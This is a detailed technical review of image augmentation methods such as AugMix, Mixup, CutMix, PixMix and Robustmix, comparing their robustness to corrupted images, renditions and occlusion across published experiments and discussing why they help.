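AugMix looks weaker in a recent comparison with shorter training. In *Suppress and Diversify*, a ResNet-50 trained for 90 epochs had an mCE of 76.7% with ordinary training, 72.8% with AugMix, 71.7% with Mixup and 70.3% with TrivialAugment. These runs used PyTorch's version of AugMix, without the consistency loss. The comparison did not include PixMix or AugMax, so it is unclear whether these methods, which beat AugMix, would also beat TrivialAugment.

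### Combining AugMix with other augmentations

Adding more augmentations to AugMix can remove nearly all of its benefit. Huang and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 for 100 epochs with AugMix, Mixup and CutMix in several arrangements. The table gives errors in percent.

| Training | Clean error | Error on CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21.3 | 50.0 |
| AugMix | 20.6 | 33.3 |
| AugMix, then Mixup, then CutMix on every image | 23.4 | 50.1 |
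| AugMix, then either Mixup or CutMix at random | 22.6 | 40.6 |
| AugMix with Mixup for 50 epochs, then with CutMix for 50 | 21.1 | 37.6 |

Applying all three to every image left the network no better on corrupted images than ordinary training. Milder mixing did not fix this, since eight other combinations of settings gave errors between 49.1% and 51.2%. Applying one image-mixing method at a time did less damage, but every arrangement was worse than AugMix alone. Huang and colleagues suggest that the combined changes make the images too hard to recognise and manifold intrusion more likely.

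CutMix combined better with PixMix. In experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues, adding CutMix raised error on CIFAR-100-C from 30.5% to 30.9%, but lowered error on the CIFAR-100 version of ImageNet-C-bar from 36.7% to 35.5% and clean error from 20.3% to 19.9%.

Adding DeepAugment, which changes images in ways that AugMix's operations cannot, helped much more than replacing AugMix with AugMax. In Wang and colleagues' tests with ResNet-18, adding DeepAugment to AugMix raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 34.6% to 45.8%, compared with a gain of 0.43 points from switching to AugMax. It also lowered accuracy on clean images by 2.7 points. The benefit was much smaller on small images, where Siedel and colleagues found that adding DeepAugment raised AugMix's accuracy on CIFAR-100-C only from 63.0% to 63.4% and lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 points.

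Simple augmentations can also work well together without AugMix or fractals. In the same 2025 study, TrivialAugment combined with random erasing and patches of noise reached 71.2% on CIFAR-100-C. Random erasing blanks out part of the image, as Cutout does, and the noise types differed from those in the test set. IPMix's published accuracy is 71.4%, but with a deeper network. Siedel and colleagues' own pipeline combines generated images, style transfer and TrivialAugment. Adding Mixup and CutMix to it lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, much as it had harmed AugMix.

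*Suppress and Diversify* changes the network's first layer instead of the images. During the first epochs, it keeps the half of the filters whose outputs change least when an image is corrupted, and replaces the rest with flipped or transposed copies of those it kept. Combined with AugMix, it lowered the mCE on ImageNet-C from 72.8% to 68.1%, but clean accuracy fell from 76.2% to 74.9%. The method selects filters using images with added noise and altered contrast, both of which overlap with ImageNet-C. On ImageNet-C-bar, where the corruptions look different, the combination did slightly worse than AugMix alone (75.4% against 74.8%).

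## Which methods hold up under corruptions and renditions?

AugMix and PixMix hold up best on corrupted images. Mixup helps less, and CutMix on its own usually does no better than ordinary training. None of these methods makes much difference on renditions. The most reliable evidence comes from studies in which one team trained all the methods in the same setting, because baselines from different papers can differ by as much as a new method improves on them.

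### Corruption and occlusion on CIFAR

In the AugMix experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues trained four convolutional networks on the CIFAR datasets with each method. They left out the AutoAugment operations that overlap with the test corruptions. The table shows the average percentage error across the four networks.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.4 | 29.0 | 55.6 |
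| Cutout | 4.9 | 30.2 | 56.1 |
| Mixup | 5.2 | 23.5 | 52.6 |
| CutMix | 5.0 | 30.3 | 55.5 |
| AutoAugment | 5.0 | 26.0 | 52.5 |
| AugMix | 5.1 | 12.5 | 38.3 |

On clean CIFAR-10 images, all six methods scored within half a point of each other. On CIFAR-10-C, the CutMix networks made more than twice as many mistakes as the AugMix networks. Mixup beat ordinary training on both corrupted sets with all four networks. CutMix did 0.2 to 2.8 points worse than ordinary training on CIFAR-10-C with all four networks, and made almost no difference on CIFAR-100-C.

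Chun, Oh and colleagues, who also introduced CutMix, found the same weakness in it in *An Empirical Evaluation on Robustness and Uncertainty of Regularization Methods* (2019). They trained PyramidNet-200 on CIFAR-100 for 300 epochs with each method. They then measured corruption error, and occlusion error with a black square covering the central quarter of each test image. All figures are errors in percent.

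| Training | Clean | Corrupted | Occluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.45 | 45.11 | 72.19 |
| Cutout | 16.53 | 51.65 | 27.00 |
| Mixup | 15.63 | 42.81 | 56.80 |
| CutMix | 14.23 | 49.83 | 32.16 |
| Gaussian noise | 19.49 | 42.01 | 73.23 |

CutMix had the lowest clean error, but its corruption error was 4.7 points higher than ordinary training's. Even a network trained without mirroring and cropping had a lower corruption error (48.7%) than CutMix, although its clean error was 7.6 points higher.

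Training on Gaussian noise gave the lowest corruption error in the table, but the gain came entirely from the noise corruptions, where the error fell from 74.6% to 54.6%. The error rose slightly on blur and weather corruptions and barely changed on digital ones. Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions, and the rule against training on them is meant to exclude this kind of gain. Cutout raised the error by 15 points on noise and by 3.6 to 4.6 points on the other three groups.

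### The same comparison on ImageNet

Chun and colleagues repeated the test with ResNet-50 on ImageNet. In the table, the clean and occluded columns are plain error rates in percent.

| Training | Clean | Occluded | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.68 | 46.01 | 78.58 | 86.63 | 64.99 | 80.24 | 77.55 |
| Cutout | 22.93 | 29.72 | 79.94 | 85.37 | 65.34 | 81.87 | 78.01 |
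| Mixup | 22.58 | 44.20 | 73.09 | 81.49 | 58.83 | 74.42 | 71.88 |
| CutMix | 21.60 | 30.09 | 80.88 | 84.87 | 64.11 | 83.95 | 78.29 |

The paper also labels the figures for the four corruption groups as error rates, but they must be relative to AlexNet's error. Their average, weighted by the number of corruption types in each group (three for noise, four for each of the others), is exactly the mCE in the last column.

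Mixup lowered the error on all four groups of corruptions by five to six points. CutMix did slightly better than ordinary training on blur and weather but worse on noise and digital corruptions, so its mCE was 0.7 points higher. Its one large gain was on occlusion, where the error fell by 16 points. Cutout did equally well there, but its training images contain blank squares of the same size as the one that covers part of the image in the test. CutMix's training images contain no blank squares, so similarity between the training and test images explains less of its gain.

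The PixMix experiments test more methods and include unfamiliar corruptions and renditions. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 for 90 epochs. The table gives plain error in percent, except for the mCE.

| Training | Clean | mCE | ImageNet-C-bar | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.9 | 78.2 | 61.0 | 63.8 |
| Cutout | 22.6 | 76.9 | 60.2 | 64.8 |
| Mixup | 22.7 | 72.7 | 55.0 | 62.3 |
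| CutMix | 22.9 | 77.8 | 59.8 | 66.5 |
| AutoAugment | 22.4 | 73.8 | 58.0 | 61.9 |
| AugMix, no consistency loss | 22.8 | 71.0 | 56.5 | 61.7 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 25.4 | 70.9 | 57.6 | 58.5 |
| PixMix | 22.6 | 65.8 | 44.3 | 60.1 |

Excluding ordinary and stylized training, the methods differ by only half a point in clean error, but their mCE ranges from 65.8% to 77.8%. PixMix's lead is even larger on ImageNet-C-bar, where its error is 10.7 points lower than that of the next-best method, Mixup.

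The ordinary network may not have received the extra 90 epochs, since its clean error equals that of a standard ResNet-50. That would make all the other methods look better against it, but it matters less for comparing them with each other. Leaving out the consistency loss affects only AugMix, which had an mCE of about 68.5% in two other studies that used the loss.

### What replicates and what depends on the recipe

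Mixup's moderate gain on corrupted images is the most consistent result. Mixup lowered ResNet-50's mCE by 5.7 points in Chun and colleagues' test and by 5.5 in the PixMix experiments. In *RegMixup*, Pinto, Yang and colleagues (2022) found that Mixup raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by 5.1 points for a Wide ResNet and 3.5 for a ResNet-50, averaged over five runs.

AugMix beats Mixup by a wide margin on the CIFAR sets. In Pinto and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100-C, ordinary training reached 52.5% accuracy, Mixup 57.0% and AugMix 68.2%. On ImageNet-C, AugMix's lead seems to depend on the consistency loss. Without that loss, AugMix was 1.7 points ahead of Mixup in the PixMix experiments but 1.1 points behind in the 90-epoch runs of *Suppress and Diversify*. A standard library's AugMix function, used without the consistency loss, may therefore not beat Mixup on ImageNet-C.

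CutMix's results vary most with the rest of the training recipe. Chun and colleagues combined it with ShakeDrop, which randomly disturbs the outputs of a network's layers during training. On CIFAR-100, this lowered CutMix's corruption error from 49.8% to 43.4%, slightly better than ShakeDrop alone (44.4%). On ImageNet, the combination's mCE was 74.7%, almost the same as ShakeDrop alone (74.9%). ShakeDrop thus removed the harm CutMix did under corruption, but the combination was little better than ShakeDrop alone. Label smoothing was less dependable, since it lowered CutMix's mCE on ImageNet by 1.7 points but raised its corruption error on CIFAR-100 by 1.2 points.

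The gap between Mixup and CutMix can also be much smaller than the five or six points in these studies. In *Optimizing Data Augmentation through Bayesian Model Selection*, ResNet-50s trained with a learned mixing strength had an mCE of 68.4% with Mixup and 70.6% with CutMix. The networks trained for only 10 and 15 epochs but reached more than 79% clean accuracy, so they must have started from well-trained weights, which could account for much of CutMix's good result.

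Other ways of combining two images seem to reduce accuracy on corrupted images less than CutMix's rectangles do, if they reduce it at all. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, *S²-FracMix* reports 46.7% accuracy on corrupted images with CutMix and between 50.6% and 51.4% with four other image-mixing methods, including FMix and Puzzle Mix. The paper gives no result for ordinary training, so these figures don't show whether the other four methods improve accuracy on corrupted images or only do less harm than CutMix.

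Even CutMix's advantage on clean images depends on the setting. It had a lower error than Mixup in Chun and colleagues' 300-epoch runs, but not in the 90-epoch PixMix runs. On Tiny-ImageNet, *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization* (2025) reports 59.1% accuracy with CutMix and 54.9% with Mixup for VGG-16, and 68.2% and 64.9% for DenseNet-121. But adding random cropping to Mixup brought it within 0.2 points of CutMix on both networks. All methods in the other studies used cropping, so cropping cannot explain CutMix's lead there.

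### AugMix's lead shrinks on unfamiliar corruptions

Another study, by Siedel and colleagues in 2025, found a pattern on smaller images similar to Mixup's narrow win over AugMix on ImageNet-C-bar. They trained a Wide ResNet with each method and also tested it on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet versions of ImageNet-C-bar. The table gives accuracy in percent from the best of three runs.

| Training | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100-C | CIFAR-100-C-bar | Tiny-ImageNet-C | Tiny-ImageNet-C-bar |
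|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.4 | 48.1 | 46.7 | 24.7 | 31.0 |
| Mixup and CutMix | 82.2 | 53.0 | 58.1 | 30.3 | 38.2 |
| AugMix | 78.8 | 63.0 | 58.3 | 36.1 | 34.0 |
| TrivialAugment | 81.9 | 65.0 | 58.6 | 39.6 | 37.4 |
| Noisy Feature Mixup and TrivialAugment | 82.3 | 68.3 | 62.5 | 40.0 | 40.4 |

AugMix beat the combination of Mixup and CutMix by ten points on CIFAR-100-C, but by only 0.2 points on CIFAR-100-C-bar. On Tiny-ImageNet, AugMix was 5.8 points ahead on the ImageNet-C corruption types and 4.2 points behind on the C-bar types. Much of AugMix's advantage over image mixing therefore seems specific to the 15 corruption types in ImageNet-C, some of which produce images similar to those AugMix trains on.

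The unfamiliar corruptions may also favour image mixing. According to the survey by Wang and colleagues, the CIFAR version includes lines, sparkles and a checkerboard, all of which hide parts of the picture. Random erasing, which trains a network on partly hidden objects, raised accuracy by 0.7 points on CIFAR-100-C but by 5.7 points on CIFAR-100-C-bar. A method's rank on either test set alone therefore depends partly on which corruptions the set includes.

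Noisy Feature Mixup combined with TrivialAugment had the highest accuracy in every column of the table. Its lead over TrivialAugment alone was 3.3 points on CIFAR-100-C and 3.8 on CIFAR-100-C-bar, so the gain from adding blending and noise did not shrink on unfamiliar corruptions.

### Renditions and newly collected photographs

In the PixMix experiments, stylized training had the lowest error on the renditions in ImageNet-R, but it lowered that error by only 5.3 points. This is less than a tenth of the gap for an ordinary ResNet-50, whose error is 56 points higher on renditions than on photographs of the same classes. Stylized training also resembles the test, because it repaints training photographs in artistic styles, and it raised clean error by 1.5 points. PixMix lowered rendition error by 3.7 points without raising clean error. CutMix raised rendition error by 2.7 points, and Cutout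 raised it by 1.0.

Pinto and colleagues tested Mixup and AugMix on renditions as well, along with three other collections:

- ImageNet-Sketch contains hand-drawn sketches of the ImageNet classes.
- ImageNet-V2 contains 10,000 newer photographs, collected about a decade after the original test set by the same procedure.
- ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unaltered photographs that ImageNet models find hard to classify.

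They also tested their own method, RegMixup, which keeps the unmixed image in training. Its loss is

loss = cross-entropy(f(x), y) + cross-entropy(f(x̃), ỹ)

where x̃ and ỹ are the blended image and label. The ordinary term teaches the network about clean images, which allows much stronger blending. Pinto and colleagues chose α = 10 or 20, so most blends are close to half and half. Training took about 1.5 times as long as ordinary training, compared with 1.2 times for Mixup and almost four times for AugMix. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50 in percent.

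| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.60 | 64.53 | 36.41 | 24.72 | 2.76 |
| Mixup | 77.15 | 64.58 | 39.05 | 26.34 | 3.29 |
| AugMix | 76.88 | 64.94 | 38.29 | 25.61 | 2.63 |
| RegMixup | 77.68 | 65.66 | 39.76 | 26.98 | 5.96 |

Mixup again gave a small gain on renditions, slightly larger in this study than AugMix's. AugMix did better on ImageNet-R in both the PixMix and NoisyMix comparisons, so it is unclear which of the two is better on renditions. Both beat ordinary training in all three studies.

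On ImageNet-V2, the gains almost disappeared. All four networks lost about 12 points on the newer photographs, so none of the three methods noticeably reduced the drop. Mixup classified only five more images out of 10,000 correctly than ordinary training did. RegMixup gained 1.1 points over ordinary training, the same amount as on the original test set.

The contrast between artificial corruptions and new photographs is even clearer on CIFAR-10, which has two newer test sets of natural photographs, CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2. With a Wide ResNet, AugMix raised accuracy by 13.4 points on CIFAR-10-C but by only 0.9 and 1.1 points on the newer sets. Mixup gained 5.1 points on CIFAR-10-C, and 0.6 and 1.8 on the newer sets. RegMixup gained the most on both newer sets (2.1 and 3.3 points) but was seven points behind AugMix on CIFAR-10-C. A large gain on artificial corruptions is thus a poor guide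 to performance on new photographs. RegMixup's lead may be slightly too high because the team tuned settings on a tenth of the test set, though it left those images out of the final scores.

Modern training recipes can do much better on hard photographs, but it is unclear how much mixing contributes. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, tested 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in their training, using the same image processing for all. PyTorch's newer recipe had the highest accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of hard photographs. PyTorch's top models use Mixup and CutMix, but also TrivialAugment and random erasing. Across the 48 networks, results on most test sets were positively correlated, but there were clear exceptions, so no single test set can replace the rest.

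WILDS is a collection of datasets in which training and test data differ in ways that occur in practice, such as coming from different hospitals or regions. On its tissue, satellite and cell images, Yao and colleagues' LISA gained two to seven points by blending images of the same class. This supports choosing which images to blend by class, but it isn't evidence for ordinary Mixup or CutMix, which pair images at random.

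### Vision transformers and large pretrained models

CutMix still helps a vision transformer handle occlusion, but only when most of the image is hidden. *MergeMix* (2025) compares CutMix and Mixup on DeiT-Small, a small transformer trained on ImageNet for 300 epochs. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Share of image hidden | Mixup | CutMix | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78.7 | 80.2 | 1.4 |
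| 30% | 76.2 | 76.9 | 0.7 |
| 60% | 68.1 | 69.2 | 1.1 |
| 80% | 51.5 | 56.0 | 4.5 |
| 90% | 33.1 | 39.7 | 6.6 |

With the transformer, CutMix's lead over Mixup was no larger when up to 60% of the image was covered than on complete images. With ResNet-50, CutMix led by 14 points when a quarter of the image was covered. The transformer lost little accuracy under moderate occlusion with either method, so CutMix had less room to improve it. The comparison is rough because a test's difficulty depends on which parts of an image it hides as well as how much.

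*The Impact of CutMix on Reliability and Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (Landgraf and Ulrich, 2026) found no benefit from CutMix for street scenes in fog. Landgraf and Ulrich trained three sizes of a convolutional network and three of a transformer, each with and without CutMix, to assign a class such as road or pedestrian to every pixel. They scored the overlap between predicted and true regions from 0 to 1. In clear conditions, the average score over the six networks was 0.747 without CutMix and 0.751 with it. In the densest fog, it was 0.585 either way. The transformers generally withstood fog better than the convolutional networks, so the choice of network mattered more than CutMix. CutMix mainly affected how well the networks' confidence matched their accuracy.

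Pretraining can reduce the benefit of augmentation. Siedel and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained vision transformer on Tiny-ImageNet for 20 epochs and trained a ResNeXt on Tiny-ImageNet from scratch. With ordinary augmentation, the transformer reached 54.6% accuracy on corrupted images and the ResNeXt reached 21.6%. Adding TrivialAugment, random erasing and patches of noise raised this accuracy by 3.1 points for the transformer and 12.8 for the ResNeXt. Siedel and colleagues' own pipeline, which combines TrivialAugment with generated images and style transfer, raised it by 7.4 points for the transformer and 25.8 for the ResNeXt over ordinary augmentation.

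Augmentation therefore still helped after pretraining, but much less. The two networks also differ in architecture, so pretraining may not explain the whole difference. None of the added augmentations combined two training images, so the results don't show whether Mixup or CutMix would have helped the transformer.

Results for models pretrained on web images are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues tested popular networks of many sizes and found that larger models and larger training sets do not necessarily improve robustness to corruption. Web-trained models may also do well on ImageNet-C because their training data included similarly damaged images. Li and colleagues cite evidence that tests of image style likewise overlap with the LAION-400M web collection. A web-trained model's high ImageNet-R score may therefore reflect the many paintings and cartoons in its training data rather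 than an ability to handle unfamiliar styles.

LAION-C, the test that Li and colleagues built to avoid this overlap, would suit a direct comparison of mixing methods. In 2025, the best of 58 models matched or outperformed the best human observers on this test. Those models differ in architecture, size and training data, so their scores do not isolate the effect of mixing. Isolating it would require fine-tuning one large pretrained model with and without each method. One of LAION-C's distortions covers an image with patches of other pictures, much as CutMix does in training, so the results for that distortion would need to be reported separately.

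## Why do some methods help under corruption and others mainly on clean images?

The best-supported explanation is that a method protects against a corruption when some of its training images look like that corruption. AugMix sometimes produces blurred or speckled images. CutMix pastes a patch of one photograph onto another, so its images resemble partly hidden objects but not noisy or foggy ones. Other proposed explanations are the image frequencies a network relies on, the shape of the mask, and how flat the loss is around the trained weights. The frequency explanation has experimental support but fails for fog. The evidence for the other two is mostly correlational, and none of the four explains why CutMix sometimes does worse than ordinary training.

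### Measuring how closely training images resemble a corruption

In a small first experiment on CIFAR-10, Mintun and colleagues trained each network on one kind of alteration, overlaying randomly altered copies of every image, and tested it on motion blur. Networks trained with shifts, shears or rotations made clearly fewer mistakes than the baseline, while networks trained with colour changes did not. None of the networks had trained on motion blur, but overlaid shifted copies of an image look much like it.

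To extend this to other corruptions, they needed a distance between an augmentation and a corruption. They describe any image change t by its average effect on the last hidden layer of an ordinarily trained network:

f(t) = average over images x of [features of t(x) − features of x]

The minimal sample distance (MSD) compares the corruption's average effect with the closest of many random samples a of the augmentation:

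MSD = min_a ‖f(a) − average f(c)‖

where c runs over random instances of the corruption. In an invented example with two features, the corruption's average effect is (2, 0) and three augmentation samples have the effects (0, 1), (1.8, 0.3) and (−3, 0). The second sample is closest, so the MSD is 0.36. The average of the three samples is much further away, at 2.44.

The minimum is the right choice if a network can learn from rare examples, and a second experiment suggests that it can. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur and tested them on impulse noise. The error stayed low until almost none of the training images contained impulse noise. The MSD stayed low too, while the distance between averages grew steadily.

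For the main test, they trained a network on each of the 512 subsets of AugMix's nine operations and compared MSD with error on CIFAR-10-C. The Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruption types. It was low for brightness, possibly because brightness varies so much between ordinary images that the features represent it poorly.

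The effects depended on which operation was added, so the correlation is hard to explain just by larger sets of operations being better at everything. Adding solarizing, which creates bright pixels, brought an augmentation much closer to impulse noise but hardly closer to motion blur, while adding horizontal shifts did the reverse. Together with the two training experiments, this indicates that similarity itself lowers error.

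How networks benefit is less clear. The correlation remained strong when Mintun and colleagues kept the weights fixed and only recomputed the batch normalization statistics on augmented images, so some of the benefit may come from rescaling features rather than learning new ones.

The analysis excludes Mixup because its mixed labels make the effect of the images hard to isolate. The similarity explanation therefore has direct support for AugMix but only indirect support for the difference between Mixup and CutMix.

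### ImageNet-C-bar: a test with dissimilar corruptions

If similarity drives the gains, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C-bar to test this:

1. They adapted filters and noise patterns from the web into 30 new corruption types, including warps, blurs, colour distortions and patterns that hide parts of the image.
2. They assembled many candidate test sets, keeping only those about as hard as ImageNet-C for an ordinarily trained network.
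3. They measured how far each corruption type moved the candidate sets away from ImageNet-C in the feature space.
4. They kept the ten types with the largest average shift, at five severities each.

This procedure was fixed before any results for special augmentations were seen, so the corruptions were not chosen to make particular methods fail. The table gives the error of ResNet-50 in percent. Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of the training images.

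| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

About 60% of AugMix's gain carried over to the new corruptions, compared with about an eighth of Patch Gaussian's, although the two methods had almost the same error on ImageNet-C. AugMix varies its images in more ways, so some of them are more likely to resemble a new corruption.

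Even the 5.3-point improvement may overstate how well AugMix handles unfamiliar corruptions. Nearly half of it comes from a single corruption type, blue noise sample, on which the error fell from 68.6% to 43.2%. This corruption adds dark pixels much as impulse noise adds bright ones, so measuring similarity in the feature space may have wrongly marked it as dissimilar. On two other types, sparkles and inverse sparkles, AugMix improved on ordinary training by at most 0.3 points.

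Five pretrained models that don't rely mainly on augmentation had errors on ImageNet-C-bar between 3.4 points lower and 1.1 points higher than on ImageNet-C, so ImageNet-C-bar is not simply a harder test.

Stylized ImageNet fits the similarity explanation less well. Its repainted images look like none of the corruptions in ImageNet-C, yet it lost two thirds of its gain when tested on ImageNet-C-bar. Mintun and colleagues suggest that it mainly helps with corruptions of fine detail, which are less common in ImageNet-C-bar. This difference could also explain part of the other methods' losses.

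### Which frequencies does a network rely on?

Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are slow changes in brightness across the picture, and high frequencies are fine detail. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, measured a network's sensitivity to each frequency by adding one wave at a time to the test images:

altered image = X + r · v · U

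Here U is the wave, v is its strength, and r is randomly +1 or −1. A Fourier sensitivity map plots the error rate for every wave on a grid, with the lowest frequencies in the centre.

A network trained normally on CIFAR-10 was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Training on Gaussian noise made the network much less sensitive to high frequencies but slightly more sensitive to the lowest ones. This matches its results on corruptions, because noise disturbs fine, high-frequency detail far more than the broad shapes that dominate photographs, while fog and contrast changes act mostly on low frequencies.

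Yin and colleagues tested whether frequency is the cause by filtering every image before it reached the network, in both training and testing. A low-pass filter removes fine detail, and a high-pass filter removes gradual changes across the image. The table shows percent accuracy on CIFAR-10-C.

| Training | Shot noise | Gaussian blur | Pixelation | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.7 | 72.7 | 73.2 | 90.0 | 82.3 |
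| Gaussian noise | 92.3 | 79.1 | 89.8 | 71.9 | 57.0 |
| Low-pass filter | 74.5 | 89.3 | 91.6 | 81.9 | 69.2 |
| High-pass filter | 53.7 | 64.5 | 62.3 | 88.1 | 78.1 |
| AutoAugment | 78.3 | 88.4 | 70.7 | 94.6 | 95.3 |

A low-pass filter, which forces the network to use low frequencies, raised accuracy on noise, blur and pixelation and lowered it on fog and contrast, as training on noise did. A high-pass filter lowered accuracy on all five, but by much less on fog and contrast. Because the filters directly control which frequencies reach the network, these results are causal evidence that the frequencies it uses affect its accuracy on these corruptions.

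AutoAugment mostly avoided the trade-off. Without its brightness and contrast operations, it still improved accuracy on noise, blur, fog and contrast, and lost accuracy only on pixelation, by 2.5 points. A simple shift from high to low frequencies could not produce gains on both noise and fog. AugMix borrows its operations from AutoAugment, so varied operations may help it in the same way.

A further experiment shows where the frequency explanation fails. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise whose average strength at each frequency matched that of fog. The network became less sensitive to low-frequency waves, as expected, but its accuracy in the densest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%.

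The noise matched fog's frequencies but did not look like fog, so this result favours visual similarity over frequency as an explanation. But fog is difficult for both explanations, because in Mintun and colleagues' comparison of published methods, AutoAugment's distance to fog did not predict its error on fog.

### Robustmix: tying the label to low frequencies

Ngnawé, Heek and colleagues (2023), in *Robustmix*, used the frequency idea to change Mixup itself. Their method splits images into a low and a high frequency band at a random cutoff c, and blends each band with its own mixing coefficient:

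mixed image = Low(λ_L x₁ + (1 − λ_L) x₂) + High(λ_H x₁ + (1 − λ_H) x₂)

Each band counts in the label according to its energy, the sum of its squared pixel values. If e is the low band's share of the total energy, the first image's share of the label is

e λ_L + (1 − e) λ_H

Suppose the low band has 95% of the energy, and the first image supplies 80% of the low band and 10% of the high band. The first image's share of the label is then 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.765. Most of the energy in photographs is in the low frequencies, so fine detail has little influence on the label.

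With ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet for 600 epochs, ordinary training gave an mCE of 78.1% and clean accuracy of 76.3%, Mixup gave 67.5% and 78.2%, and Robustmix gave 61.2% and 77.1%. Robustmix's clean accuracy was therefore about one point lower than Mixup's, but its mCE was 6.3 points lower. Robustmix also lost less accuracy than Mixup when Ngnawé and colleagues removed high frequencies from the test images, so it changed what the network relied on.

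The most informative comparison kept the mixed images and changed only the labels. When the cutoff c replaced the energy share e in the label formula, mCE rose to 67.7%, almost exactly Mixup's level, and clean accuracy rose to 77.6%. The benefit over Mixup therefore depends on how the label divides weight between the bands. Blending within the bands was just as important. Taking the entire low band from one image and the high band from the other, with energy-based labels, gave an mCE of 75.3% and a clean accuracy of only 68.6%.

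These experiments show that training labels can shift a network towards low frequencies and make it more robust to corruption. They don't show that ordinary Mixup works this way. They also don't fully separate the effect of relying on low frequencies from the effect of training on images similar to corrupted ones. Robustmix often trains on a photograph overlaid with another picture's fine detail, using a label that gives that detail almost no weight, and such an image resembles one with damaged fine detail.

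### What the shape of the mask changes

Park and colleagues extended the earlier expansion of the Mixup loss to any mask. Mixing still adds a penalty on steep slopes, but its effect on a pair of pixels j and k now depends on the coefficient

a_jk = E[(1 − M_j)(1 − M_k)]

where 1 − M_j is the second image's share of pixel j. The penalty is proportional to

Σ_j Σ_k a_jk s_j s_k d_jk

Here s_j is the slope of the network's score with respect to pixel j, and d_jk is the average of (r_j − x_j)(r_k − x_k) over training images r. The value of d_jk measures whether pixels j and k tend to change together when another image replaces x.

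When λ = 0.5, each image in Mixup supplies half of every pixel, so a_jk = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for every pair. In CutMix, a_jk is the chance that the pasted box covers both pixels. For simplicity, we assume that a box crossing one edge of the image continues at the opposite edge, so that it covers every pixel equally often. A box with half the image's area has sides √0.5 ≈ 0.707 times as long as the image's.

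- For a pixel paired with itself, the coefficient is the chance that the box covers it, which is 0.5.
- The most distant pixels are half an image apart both horizontally and vertically. In each direction, the box spans both with a chance of 2 × (0.707 − 0.5) = 0.414, so the coefficient is 0.414² ≈ 0.17.
- The average over all pairs is 0.25, the same as for Mixup, because the box always covers half of the image.

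CutMix therefore puts more of the penalty on nearby pixels and less on distant ones. Park and colleagues found a corresponding difference in trained networks, where the products of slopes for nearby pixels were smaller after CutMix than after Mixup.

They argue that this explains the results under corruption. Noise and similar damage destroy local information, so relationships between distant pixels matter more, and Mixup should do better. As predicted, their ResNet-50 trained with Mixup had the highest accuracy on ImageNet-C, at 51.7%, compared with 44.2% for CutMix and 42.6% for ordinary training. Their two hybrid methods scored between Mixup and CutMix. HMix, which pastes a smaller box and blends the rest, reached 46.4%, and GMix, which pastes a soft-edged spot, reached 46.0%.

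The formula does not support this argument. For a given λ, no mask has a smaller slope penalty than Mixup's uniform one, because the average of a square is never less than the square of the average. Independent noise changes the score mainly through the slopes at single pixels, and CutMix's coefficient for these slopes is twice Mixup's (0.5 against 0.25). The formula therefore implies that CutMix should resist noise better than Mixup, but in Chun and colleagues' experiments CutMix increased the error on noise.

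In practice, neither method penalises this kind of sensitivity much. Suppose the score rises with one pixel and falls equally with its neighbour. Adjacent pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so replacing both changes the score very little, and the penalty is nearly zero under either method. Noise changes the two pixels independently, so it can change the score a lot. Blur is a large, coordinated change, and an expansion around the clean image is of little use for predicting the effect of changes that large.

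The hybrid results are more useful because they come from deliberately changing the mask. But HMix and GMix also blend more of the image than CutMix does, so their gains could come from the faded appearance of blended images rather than from the coefficients.

The coefficients may be more relevant to clean images. Park and colleagues trained networks on a 100-class ImageNet subset, using either large crops, which make objects small, or small crops, which make them large. They expected nearby pixels to matter more for small objects. CutMix beat Mixup by 6.1 points with large crops but trailed it by 0.7 points with small ones. Crop size also affects how often a pasted box contains only background, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of pixel distance either.

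### Does Mixup distort what a network learns?

In the FMix paper, Harris and colleagues claim that Mixup distorts the functions a network learns and that CutMix does not. They trained separate variational autoencoders on ordinary, Mixup and CutMix images from CIFAR-10. These networks compress each image into a short code and then reconstruct it. They then estimated the mutual information between ordinary test images and their codes, which measures how much information about an image its code retains. The estimate was 78.1 for ordinary training, 70.4 for Mixup and 83.2 for CutMix.

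One study concludes that Mixup discourages a network from learning details specific to individual images, while CutMix preserves such details. If noise and blur destroy those details, this could explain why CutMix networks fail under corruption. In the same study, Mixup classifiers were more accurate than CutMix classifiers on images with added uniform noise.

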